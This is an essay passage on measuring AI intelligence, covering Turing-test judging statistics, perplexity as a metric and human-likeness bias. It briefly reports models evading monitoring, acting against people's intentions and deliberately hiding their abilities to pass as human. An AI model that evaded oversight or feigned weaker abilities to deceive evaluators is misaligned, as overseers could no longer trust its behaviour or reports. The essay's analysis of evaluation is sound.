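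Riedl's Lovelace 2.0 test scores a machine without comparing it with other machines. A judge might ask for a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct the boy, and the girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. If the machine succeeds, the judge sets a harder challenge, and continues until the machine fails. The score is the number of rounds passed, averaged over the judges. If three judges stop after 4, 7 and 10 successful rounds, the score is 7.

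A human still judges each round, but the number of rounds passed can separate a machine that can barely tell a story from one that can meet a dozen awkward demands. However, the difficulty of a round depends on the judge. One judge may add a talking cat in each round, while another asks for a sonnet in the second and a sonnet that reads the same backwards in the third. Averaging over many judges reduces this problem, as long as the judges for different machines are similar.

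Conversation can also be graded directly. Legg and Hutter describe a company, Artificial Intelligence NV, that planned to assess its chatbot with measures researchers use for children's speech, such as vocabulary and sentence length. The chatbot would then have a language age as well as a pass or a fail. That might have worked for the chatbots of the time, but a language model can write long sentences full of rare words, so it would reach the top of the scale.

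### Compression and perplexity

Mahoney's proposal to replace the Turing test with text compression removes the judge, because the score is the number of bits a program needs to store a text. A program needs one bit to record a word it gave a probability of 1/2, three bits for a probability of 1/8, and ten for 1/1,024, so good predictions produce a short file. Legg and Hutter compare the proposal to tests in which pupils fill in missing words.

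The Hutter Prize, which rewards programs that compress a large extract from Wikipedia, counts the size of the program as well as the compressed file, so nobody can win by hiding the text inside the program. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) reports that by early 2024 the record was a file about 8.9 times smaller than the original.

Liu also explains a proposal that connects the score to the verdict it would replace. Imagine a perfect judge who reads a stream of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token, the judge works out how much likelier it was to come from a person than from the machine, and stops when the odds reach ten to one. The number of tokens this takes is roughly

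$$T \approx \frac{\ln 10}{L - L_\infty}$$

Here *L* is the machine's average error in predicting human text, and *L*∞ is the smallest error possible, which is above zero because people are never completely predictable. Liu estimates the difference at 0.14 for GPT-4, so a perfect judge would need about 16 tokens to tell its text from a person's. Liu estimates from results of the online game *Human or Not?* that real people need 5 to 14 times as many, or about 80 to 230 tokens. If a better model halved the difference, judges would need twice as many tokens to detect it.

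On this account, a Turing test of fixed length is a threshold on a continuous quantity. A model that lasts 190 tokens fails a 200-token test, and one that lasts 210 passes. But the account leaves out a lot, because it assumes a judge who reads without asking questions and a machine that tries to write exactly like the people it is up against. In Jones and Bergen's games, changing the prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without changing how well the underlying model could predict text.

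In November 2026, OpenAI revived the idea of judging models by how well they predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, and published measurements for OpenAI's own. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the calculation using the sentence "I really like chocolate". We look up the probability the model gave each token after seeing only the tokens before it, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. This average is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss.

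If the model gave "really", "like" and "chocolate" probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, the negative logarithms would be 2.30, 0.69 and 1.61, and their average, the log-perplexity, would be 1.53. The perplexity is *e* raised to that power, or about 4.6 (lower is better), so the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens each time.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5's log-perplexity was about 0.99 and GPT-4's about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The typical probability that the models gave to the right token therefore rose from 37 to 40 and then 47 per cent. Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI ran these tests on a fixed set of its own computer code. They calculate that log-perplexity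 has been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025.

No pass/fail test could have shown that change of pace. But people could not tell from the numbers alone that new mathematics begins at 0.76. They found that out by giving the models mathematical problems.

Companies first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems and writing code. Perplexity covers only the first stage, so it also misses much of what a model learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Between the same two models, the score on Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 152. Mowshowitz adds that companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their perplexity figures hard to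 compare.

Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to limit AI development. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details. The first drawback is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's own measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would stop the weaker model first.

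Kaplan's other two objections are about how companies would respond to the limit. They could change their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. He would therefore track loss together with the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

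*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) adds a mathematical objection by proving that the model with better perplexity is not always more accurate. Suppose one model answers nine of ten questions correctly, giving the right answer a probability of 0.9 each time, but gives the right answer only 0.001 on the question it gets wrong. Its log-perplexity is 0.79. A more cautious model answers eight correctly, giving the right answer a probability of 0.7 each time, and gives the right answer 0.3 on the two it gets wrong. Its log-perplexity is 0.53, which is better because it is lower, although the model made twice as many mistakes. Someone who needs correct answers would learn more here from counting passes and fails.

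### When the decision is yes or no

Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. At each limit, a company would have to stop or go on, so the proposal turns a fine scale back into a yes-or-no decision. Defenders of pass/fail results can fairly say that many measurements exist to inform such decisions. A householder has to decide whether to let a robot into the kitchen, and a licensing office has to decide whether to grant a driver a licence.

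A pass/fail verdict can also reflect a rare, serious failure that an average hides. Hernández-Orallo distinguishes a system's average performance over a set of tasks from its worst performance on any of them. A household robot that does well in 99 homes but hands a toddler a knife in the hundredth would still have a high average score. A rule that fails any robot for one dangerous act is a better guide for buyers than that average.

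A test can produce a score even when the decision based on it is yes or no. In a British driving test, the examiner records each fault, and the candidate fails with more than 15 minor faults or a single serious one. The record shows whether the candidate nearly passed and what to practise. Keeping it also lets people change the threshold later without repeating the test. Someone choosing a robot to make coffee may accept one failure in ten, but someone choosing one to give out medicine shouldn't, so a verdict made for the first purpose is no use for the second.

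The best-known plan for a pass/fail verdict on general intelligence itself was in the agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025. If OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified it. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end on verification or in 2030, whichever came first.

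The panel was not quite a human-judged pass/fail test, because the companies announced no task for the system to perform. They also didn't say what evidence the panel would use or how good a system had to be. Lawyers needed an event that either had or hadn't happened, which shows why people want verdicts. But with a sharp threshold, two systems that barely differed could have received opposite verdicts, with a very large amount of money depending on the result. A contract could instead have reduced the payments gradually as a score rose, but the companies would first have had to agree on a score.

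In April 2026, the companies amended the agreement so that the clause no longer governs OpenAI's payments. The payments now continue through 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress, up to a maximum total. The date and the total are both much easier to check than general intelligence.

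## Do different judges reach the same verdict?

If OpenAI and Microsoft's panel of experts had declared a system AGI, a second panel might well have disagreed. Verdicts on the same machine can differ because of luck, the judges' standards or skills, or the organisers' rules. Asking more judges reduces the effect of luck but doesn't fix a badly chosen rule.

### The luck in a small sample

In 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy, fooled about a third of its judges. The organisers of the event, held at the Royal Society in London, announced that it was the first program to pass the Turing test. According to the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), 30 judges each held five pairs of five-minute chats, one with a human and one with a machine in each pair. To pass, a machine had to fool judges more than 30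 per cent of the time.

Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* gives Eugene's score as 10 judges out of 30. With nine, it would have scored exactly 30 per cent and failed, so the announced pass depended on one judge's decision.

A confidence interval shows how much luck could have affected the score. For a small sample, the Wilson formula works well:

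$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the share of judges fooled (1/3), *n* is the number of judges (30), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The interval is 0.352 ± 0.160, or about 19 to 51 per cent. Eugene's true rate, meaning the share of an unlimited number of similar judges it would fool, could plausibly be anywhere in that range. The range includes both the 30 per cent threshold and the stricter threshold of half the judges, so the result can't show whether Eugene's true rate was above or below either one.

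The table gives the chance that a program would fool at least 10 of 30 judges.

| Program's true rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 20% | 6% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 30% | 41% |
| 40% | 82% |
| 50% | 98% |

The organisers also tested five programs and announced the best result. If each program had a true rate of 25 per cent and the results were independent, at least one would pass about two times in three.

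*Eugene Goostman has done it again!*, a blog post about the event, treats the 33 per cent result as progress, because Eugene had fooled 25 per cent of its judges in 2008 and 29.17 per cent in 2012. Eugene's developers had worked on it between tests, so it may have improved, but an unchanged program could easily have produced all three figures. The organisers would have needed about 770 judges for a score of 33 per cent to show that Eugene's true rate was above 30 per cent. Hernández-Orallo called the publicity "preposterous" and noted that the result was not significantly different from earlier ones in the Loebner Prize.

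Even the wide interval is valid only if the 30 judges were a random sample from a larger group. It is hard to say what that group would be, because the judges included an actor from the sitcom *Red Dwarf* and the member of the House of Lords who had led the campaign for Turing's posthumous pardon.

### Humans mistaken for machines

The first Loebner contest, held in Boston in 1991, shows how the choice of judges can affect the verdicts. Shieber (1994), who was one of the contest's referees, describes it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. The organisers advertised for judges in a newspaper, asking for little more than typing ability, then interviewed applicants and chose people with "no special expertise in computer science". They knew that no program of the time could pass under open questioning, so they limited each conversation to one topic and told the judges not to use "trickery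 or guile".

Ten judges each spent about seven minutes with each of six programs and two humans. They ranked all eight from least to most human, then drew a line between those they took for machines and those they took for people. On average, they ranked both humans above every program. But in their yes-or-no verdicts, judges took a program for a human in 8 of 60 cases. Three of the ten also mistook one of the humans, Cynthia Clay, for a machine, although the contest's organiser, Robert Epstein, counted only two such mistakes. Clay was answering questions about Shakespeare, and one judge reasoned that no human would know so much about him.

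Other people besides Clay have failed. In the 2003 contest, two judges rated each of the two hidden humans "definitely a machine", the lowest possible rating.

Five of the ten judges at the 1991 Loebner Prize competition took the winning program for a human. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", so a reply that made no sense could pass for whimsy. Shieber asked the program's author, Joseph Weintraub, how he would show that it was a machine. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish and waiting to see whether the program repeated it, but the rules against trickery didn't allow that. Computer experts could readily tell all six programs from the humans, so a panel of experts would probably have been unanimous.

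But the even split doesn't prove that the judges had different standards. Each held a separate conversation, and some may have typed something that the program handled badly.

### The same conversation, different judges

Rathi, Bergen and Jones, in *Judging the Judges*, removed that difference by showing the same conversations to several people. Students played 616 two-party games of up to five minutes. Another 50 people from the same population then read 50 transcripts each and gave their own verdicts, which matched the original judge's 68 per cent of the time.

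That sounds reasonable until we allow for luck, since two people who tossed coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is how often the judges agree, and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance, given how often each of them says "human". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If two judges each say "human" half the time, *p*ₑ is 0.5. If they agree on 70 conversations out of 100, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.4. The correction matters most when one verdict is rare, as in the Remote Labor Index's early results, where judges failed nearly every project and so would have agreed on most of them by chance.

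Rathi and colleagues report a kappa of 0.43 between the readers and the original judges, and 0.54 among the readers themselves. They call this moderate. (With verdicts split as evenly as these, 68 per cent agreement would normally give a kappa of about 0.36, but the conclusion is much the same.)

The readers were right 60 per cent of the time and the judges who had asked the questions 64 per cent. The difference is not significant, so choosing the questions helped little. In BotPrize, a contest for video-game characters that play like people, some critics expected spectators to judge better than players, because players have to avoid being killed while they judge. Hernández-Orallo notes that the 2014 contest used both spectators and players as judges.

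Shared background seems to matter more. In an earlier experiment by the same group, the readers and the original judges came from different populations and agreed only 55 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. This fits with the gap between students and online workers in Jones and Bergen's games.

### Experts with a shared marking guide

An obvious remedy is to give trained judges clear criteria. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested this with three certified psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*. Four language models wrote 360 replies to invented messages about problems such as depression, psychosis and addiction. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with a marking guide and discussing their differences. Each then marked every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and likelihood of harm,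 without knowing which model had written which reply.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between the replies. By the usual guidelines, a figure below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent. The figure for a single psychiatrist was 0.27, so almost three-quarters of the variation came from differences between markers and from error.

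Averaging the ratings of several judges improves reliability in the same way as adding tasks to a test. With judges in place of tasks, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.53 for the average of three psychiatrists, which matches the figure the researchers report. It would take nine psychiatrists to reach 0.77 and 25 to reach 0.90.

But some of the disagreement was systematic. One quality the experts rated was how clearly a reply acknowledged the limits of an AI. Expert C gave 92 per cent of the replies 2 out of 5 because they didn't explicitly remind users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A thought it was enough for a reply not to claim to be therapy and to suggest professional help, and gave marks of 3, 4 and 5. With a pass mark of 3, Expert A would have passed essentially every reply and Expert C would have failed at least nine in ten.

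Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, shows how unusual this pattern is:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D*ₒ is the disagreement between the markers, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement we would expect if we shuffled all their marks at random. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.67. Alpha was −0.20 for acknowledging limits, so the psychiatrists disagreed more than we would expect from shuffled marks.

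The experts also disagreed more about replies that might encourage suicide, where a wrong verdict could do the most damage, than about replies on attention disorders. In interviews, each explained a coherent approach. Expert A looked first for anything that could hurt someone, Expert B asked whether a reply would lead the person to seek help, and Expert C considered how the reply would work in different cultures. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the average of the three marks may not represent any expert's clinical judgement.

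The study had only three psychiatrists, and they were judging advice, not intelligence. The intraclass correlation of 0.27 may also be low partly because the replies were too similar in quality. If some had been dreadful, the psychiatrists would probably have agreed about those, and the correlation would have been higher. The finding still matters for tests such as making coffee or doing a job, where the judge also has to decide what counts as good enough. GDPval's experts had to decide this too, and they agreed 71 per cent of the time.

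### Differences that judges overlook

A Turing test has an advantage here because every verdict is either right or wrong. When judges fail to identify a machine, researchers can therefore check whether its answers differed detectably from a person's, as Zhao and colleagues did with pairs of written answers about short stories.

The researchers used only answers that showed a correct understanding of the story, so nobody could identify the machine by its mistakes. Their statistical model, which used 12 features of each text, was 98.3 per cent accurate at distinguishing people's answers from GPT-4's and 92.5 per cent accurate at distinguishing them from GPT-5's. GPT-5's answers were more like people's than GPT-4's were, but still easy to tell apart from them.

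Each person judged only one pair. Half had to say which answer was the human's and half which was the AI's. Zhao and colleagues scored them with a measure called *d*′ ("d-prime"), which separates a judge's ability to see a difference from any habit of favouring the first or second answer:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Suppose a judge has to pick out the AI's answer from two. The hit rate is how often the judge says "first" when the AI's answer comes first, and the false-alarm rate is how often the judge says "first" when it comes second. The function *z* turns each rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, and *d*′ is the first distance minus the second. If the rates are 69 and 31 per cent, the distances are 0.5 and −0.5, so *d*′ is 1. Another judge, who says "first" too readily, might have rates of 84 and 50 per cent, which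 give distances of 1 and 0, so *d*′ is still 1. A judge who can't see any difference scores 0, and one who is consistently wrong gets a negative score.

| Judge | Machine that wrote the answers | *d*′ when picking the AI's answer | *d*′ when picking the human's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

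The researchers calculated *d*′ for each pair from four verdicts in each order, so the highest possible score was only about 2.6. Allowing for that limit, people judging GPT-5's answers were right roughly 66 per cent of the time when looking for the AI and 56 per cent when looking for the human. As a judge, GPT-5 was right about nine times in ten.

When one of two answers is a human's and the other is an AI's, identifying either one also identifies the other. Yet people did much worse when the researchers asked them to pick the human's answer, which is the judge's task in a three-party Turing test, than when asked to pick the AI's. Changing one word in the instructions could therefore change how many machines pass.

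Judges also seem to have relied on an outdated clue, the length of an answer. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and judges who treated length as a sign of AI did well. GPT-5's answers were not longer than people's, but they had denser punctuation and fewer typos. Many judges still went by length. Those who often used chatbots relied more on punctuation and typos, and were better at picking the AI's answer. A machine's result may therefore depend on how up to date its judges are on the way machines write.

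The statistical model had an unfair advantage over people because it learned from pairs labelled with the right answer. GPT-5 had no labelled pairs to learn from, but it was judging its own writing and might do worse with another company's model. AI judges are also not reliably better than people. When GPT-4 was used to pick out the human's answer, it tended to choose the longer one and was usually wrong. In Rathi and colleagues' study, GPT-4o classified 81 per cent of the transcripts as conversations with humans and was right 49 per cent of the time.

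GPT-5 was also worse than people at explaining its choices. For example, it said that more detail suggested an AI, but in its verdicts it treated detail as a sign of a human. Organisers shouldn't assume that an AI judge's stated reasons produced its verdict.

GPT-5 had no instructions to write like a person in this experiment. A persona prompt with instructions to include typos and careless punctuation would remove some of the evidence, so the 92.5 per cent figure doesn't show how easily the same model could separate the two sides in a real Turing test.

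### The same machine under different rules

The same votes can produce a different result under different rules. Eugene would have failed if the threshold had been half the judges. Rules can also lead judges into mistakes. In the 1991 contest, the judges were told that at least two of the contestants were human. The organisers had planned to have four, but faulty equipment left only two. A judge who mistook Clay, one of the two, for a machine therefore had to call at least one program human. Shieber thinks this may explain one or two of the eight wrong verdicts on programs, although two judges ignored the instruction and named only one human.

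In the best-known attempt to fix the rules in advance, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the procedure.

| Part of the test | Rule |
|---|---|
| Committee | One member for each side, and a third chosen by those two |
| Judges | Three people chosen by the committee |
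| Contestants | One computer and three humans whom the judges don't know |
| Interviews | Two hours of typed conversation between each judge and each contestant |
| First condition for a pass | At least two of the three judges take the computer for a human |
| Second condition for a pass | The computer's median ranking for humanness at least equals that of two of the three humans |

These rules address several weaknesses of earlier contests. Two hours give a judge time to probe, and the ranking compares the computer with real people instead of with a fixed percentage. But three judges are very few. A computer that nobody could tell from a person might also fail the ranking up to half the time by chance.

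A session must include at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. The table shows how much this matters for the first condition, assuming the judges decide independently.

| Chance of fooling any one judge | Passes a single trial | Passes at least one of three | Passes all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 26% | 59% | 2% |
| 1/2 | 50% | 88% | 13% |
| 2/3 | 74% | 98% | 41% |

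A program with Eugene's score would be more likely than not to meet the first condition at least once in a session, but would almost never meet it three times in a row. The committee can still settle this when it writes the detailed rules. It will also have to interpret a definition of "human" that excludes anyone whose intelligence has been enhanced by machine intelligence, including an external computer. Taken literally, the definition might exclude a judge who relies on a chatbot at work, although Zhao and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users were better judges.

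The bet is still open. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil talked to Eugene after it passed, found it lacking and did not claim victory. He expected many more dubious claims first. Language models have since done far better, but in much shorter games or under other rules. Nobody seems to have held an official session with one. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, asks whether a computer will pass under the bet's rules in time. In October 2025 forecasters put the chance at 85 per cent.

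### Averaging the judges

Defenders of the Turing test can reply that disagreement between individual judges doesn't matter, because Turing never meant to rely on one judge. He wrote of an "average interrogator". *Normality and the Turing Test* (Kabbach, 2025) argues that this average is a mathematical abstraction, which organisers get by combining the verdicts of a jury. Kabbach traces the method to the nineteenth-century astronomer Adolphe Quetelet, who averaged measurements of people in the same way that astronomers averaged measurements of a star's position to reduce error.

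Averaging verdicts across many judges is a good way to reduce the effect of luck. With about 100 judges, the margin of error is at most ten percentage points either way, and with 400 it is at most five. Averaging also limits the influence of an unusual judge, such as one who thinks no person could know that much about Shakespeare.

Majority voting works less well when judges share a mistake. In Rathi and colleagues' study, readers took GPT-4o for a human 84 per cent of the time when its prompt told it to write informally and make spelling mistakes, so a single reader had a 16 per cent chance of being right. A jury of 11 such readers deciding by majority would be right less than half of one per cent of the time. A larger jury would give more consistent verdicts but would be no better at detecting the machine.

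Averaging also assumes there is one true value to find, as there is for the position of a star. The psychiatrists' marks suggest there may be several reasonable standards. Kabbach accepts a version of this problem, since judges decide what seems normal to them, and what is normal varies between cultures and periods. An average interrogator must be the average of a particular group, which the organisers choose.

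### Intelligence in the eye of the observer

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot offers a more radical reply, that a machine thinks if we respond to it in the game as a thinking thing. She denies that judges' responses are just an imperfect measurement of something else. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* contrasts her reading of Turing with two others. Behaviourists hold that thinking is nothing more than behaving as if you think. On the inductive view, which Moor defended, success in the game is evidence of thinking.

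Philosophers call a concept like this response-dependent. Colour is a common example. On one account, being red is simply looking red to normal observers in normal light. Proudfoot bases her reading largely on Turing's papers of 1948 and 1952 and on his remark that intelligence is an "emotional concept". He meant that whether a machine seems to think depends on us as well as on the machine. On her reading, the machine must appear intelligent "to an average interrogator", in an unrestricted game and in the actual world (quoted in Wheeler, *Deceptive Appearances*, 2020). The last condition rules out Block's lookup table, because nobody could build it in the actual world.

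If Proudfoot is right, one judge's odd verdict matters no more than one colour-blind person's view of a tomato's colour. But the account requires normal observers to agree most of the time, as they do about tomatoes. If students and online workers respond differently to the same machine, it would seem, on this account, to be intelligent for one group and not for the other. The machine might even stop being intelligent once people learned to judge it by its punctuation.

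Judges in a modern Turing test decide whether a participant seems human, which is different from seeming intelligent. Clay seemed like a machine to one judge because she knew so much.

Proudfoot's reply is least helpful if general intelligence means doing well across many different tasks. A robot's ability to find and make coffee doesn't depend on how observers feel about the robot. Her view may be a good account of what Turing meant by intelligence, but it defends the judges' verdict by changing what the verdict measures.

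### Choosing better judges

Organisers could instead select judges who are good at telling people from programs. The experts' success in identifying the 1991 programs supports this approach, but professional qualifications don't guarantee accuracy. In a 1972 experiment that Shieber describes, psychiatrists read conversations with paranoid patients and with PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient. The psychiatrists did no better than chance at telling the patients from the program, perhaps because real paranoid patients also give evasive and irrelevant answers.

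Judges' opinions of themselves are not much use either. In Rathi and colleagues' study, neither people's self-reported knowledge of language models nor their estimate of their own accuracy predicted how well they did. It would be safer for organisers to test candidates, for example by showing each one 20 old conversations with known answers and accepting anyone who got at least 15 right. Someone guessing would pass about 2 per cent of the time, and a judge who is right four times in five would pass about 80 per cent. The conversations would have to include recent models, or the test would select people who are good at spotting old ones.

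This would depart from Turing's wish for a jury of people who were not experts on machines, and it would make the test harder to pass. A pass would also be easier to interpret, because the organisers could publish how accurately the judges had assessed other machines. The method wouldn't work for the coffee test, which has no list of known answers. A householder who likes weak coffee isn't mistaken, so the organisers would have to agree on a standard before they could say which judges applied it well.

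## Do these tests favour human-like intelligence?

Even judges who never made a mistake in a Turing test would only be identifying which contestant was human. To win, a machine needs human mannerisms, such as typos, slow replies and gaps in its knowledge, whether or not these have anything to do with intelligence. The coffee test has a different bias. It doesn't require the robot to move or talk like a person, but people chose the task because making a drink comes naturally to them, and the robot has to do it in a kitchen that suits human hands.

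### The Seagull Test

The psychologist Robert French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, imagines an island where seagulls are the only animals people have ever seen fly. Two philosophers there try to define flying. A thrown pebble moves through the air and a balloon stays up, but neither seems to be flying, so they devise a test instead. They track a seagull and a machine on two radar screens, and certify that the machine can fly only if they can never tell which is which.

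Helicopters, jets, bats, beetles and hummingbirds all fail the Seagull Test. The philosophers admit that a machine that fails may still be able to fly, just as Turing admitted that a machine might think and still fail his test. French agrees with Turing that anything that passed the Turing test would be intelligent. But he objects that only something with human experience could pass, so the test is of little use for studying intelligence in general.

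### Flugblogs and Flugly

French thought that some ordinary-looking questions would expose any machine that hadn't lived a human life. He called them subcognitive, because the answers depend on unconscious associations. In one of his games, the judge asks for a rating from 0 to 10 of how plausible "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, and "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. A machine can't look the words up, because they don't exist. "Flugblogs" reminds English speakers of "ugh", "blob" and "bog", so it is a terrible name for food. "Flugly" has the same first syllable and contains "ugly", but it also suggests "snugly" and "cuddly", and anyone who knows the Ugly Duckling may find the ugliness endearing.

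The judge first asks a sample of people 50 to 100 questions like these, then asks both contestants the same questions. The contestant whose ratings are closer to the sample's averages is probably the human. Banning made-up words wouldn't help, because the judge could ask for a rating of dry leaves as hiding places. No definition of dry leaves mentions hiding, but somebody who remembers playing in piles of them might say 4 out of 10.

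French doubted that organisers could ban all such questions. Jokes, analogies and lines of poetry, including the sonnet in Turing's own example, depend on the same associations. Without them, a judge could ask little beyond simple facts, such as the capital of France or the number of sides of a triangle. Physical differences would also show in the answers. French imagines a being just like us except that its eyes are on its knees, so it would experience crawling, long trousers and crowded corridors quite differently. It might be as intelligent as any human, but a careful judge would still be able to tell that it wasn't one.

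He was too confident that a machine could acquire these associations only by living as we do, because people write many of them down. Simple statistics from a search engine that covered about 350 million web pages were enough to answer a sample of his questions appropriately, and language models learn from far more text.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar prediction in 2020. They imagine an octopus that listens in on an undersea cable between two islands until it can predict one person's replies, then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. They expect the octopus to give itself away when the other person asks what to do about a bear. Sugawara and Tsugita reply in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) that a language model could learn about bears from the web, and that a human on the other island might have no good answer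 either.

The Finnish test is also evidence against French's argument, because a model that had never lived in Finland competed well with Finns. Segersven and Henttonen found that judges with extensive inside knowledge could still choose wrongly if they had outdated ideas about what AI can do. But the sample was small, and the judges had no set of ratings prepared beforehand. Zhang and colleagues came closer to French's idea by including word association among their tasks, and their title describes the gap between humans and AI as narrowing, not closed.

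His scoring rule could even favour a machine. Suppose people's ratings typically differ from the average by about 2 points, while the ratings of a machine that has learned from millions of people's writing differ by about 1. Over 50 questions, the machine would almost certainly be closer to the average than its human opponent, so the judge would pick it as the human. A better rule would check whether a contestant's ratings differ from the average by as much as one person's normally do.

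The Seagull Test analogy still holds despite all this. Language models can pass as human because they learned from human writing, and an equally capable machine that had learned from something else would not.

### Pretending to be worse

The AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford complained in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995) that a machine has to hide its abilities to win. A program that won the Loebner Prize sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then corrected it at human typing speed. Jones and Bergen's games used a similar trick thirty years later, delaying messages by about 0.3 seconds per character, plus a pause to imitate thinking, so that a 30-character message took ten seconds or more.

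Hayes and Ford also argue that the game makes an imitator think about the judge's impressions. In Turing's original version, a man pretending to be a woman might say "crimson" instead of "red" because he knows that women tend to use more colour words. He would be using a theory of how women talk, whereas a woman who says "crimson" is just describing a colour. A machine in a Turing test is in the man's position all the time, and Hayes and Ford call the result "an artificial con artist". Working out what a judge expects takes a kind of intelligence, but it is only one of the many abilities that make up general intelligence.

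The persona effect fits both arguments. The prompt gave the model a particular human background to imitate, as French would have expected, and told it not to show "expansive world knowledge", as Hayes and Ford would have expected.

Hayes and Ford compare building a machine to pass the test to "gluing a beak and feathers onto an airplane". Early inventors had good reason to copy birds, since nobody knew which parts mattered. But progress sped up once engineers such as the Wright brothers stopped imitating them and worked on lift, power and control separately. A dog would lose every imitation game, although it clearly has a mind of some sort.

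*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) replies to this kind of criticism by separating Turing's idea from the contests. It argues that pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky never considered running practical Turing tests, and saw the proposal as a conceptual foundation for AI. Practical tests took over only from the early 1990s. Requiring human-like traits does no harm in a thought experiment, because nobody has to build a machine that has them. The criticism still applies to the practical tests, which are the ones language models have passed.

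### Can tricks beat a real person?

Jones and Bergen accept that a model's style helped it to win. But they point out that in a three-party test, the machine has to seem more human than a real person, and real people already make typos and use slang. They conclude that superficial traits might make a model fail but aren't enough for it to pass.

The comparison makes the test harder, but I don't think it rules out a win by tricks. A judge who thinks slang is the sign of a human will prefer whichever contestant uses more of it, and in the Finnish test colloquial language was usually a sign of the machine. A win shows that the machine was better at whatever the judge was looking for.

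Giving the tricks to a weak model is a better way to find out how much they can do, and Rahimov and colleagues did roughly that with their human-like prompt. In their harder test, the prompt seems to have helped a very small model fool many more judges, though the samples were small and the model still fell well short of a pass. This supports Jones and Bergen, at least for judges with money at stake.

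Jones and Bergen call their test a test of humanlikeness and don't claim that it measures intelligence directly. They say it shows whether a machine could stand in for a person without anyone noticing, which is useful to know for people worried about fraud or about losing a job that consists of short conversations.

A possible remedy is to let machines imitate things other than people. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) proposes a version that compares pairs of agents without using a human as the fixed reference. If one model could pass as another but not the reverse, that would be some evidence that the first is more capable, and human habits would give neither an advantage. The test would still reward imitation, though, and a jet and a seagull would each fail to pass as the other even though both can fly.

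### Failing for the wrong reason

Tests that don't require a machine to pass as a person, such as making coffee, doing freelance work and solving ARC puzzles, can still favour people if success depends on something that people find trivial and machines don't. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, distinguish performance, how well a system does on a test, from competence, what it can do under ideal conditions. For example, a nervous student may fail an exam on material she knows. Researchers often warn that a model may score well without being competent, but they much less often consider that a competent model may score badly.

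Millière and Rathkopf call this mistake auxiliary oversight. To find out whether a model knows English grammar, for example, researchers can show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better. They can also compare the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences. Hu and Frank tried both methods and often got better results from the probabilities. Some models apparently followed the rule but had trouble answering questions about it.

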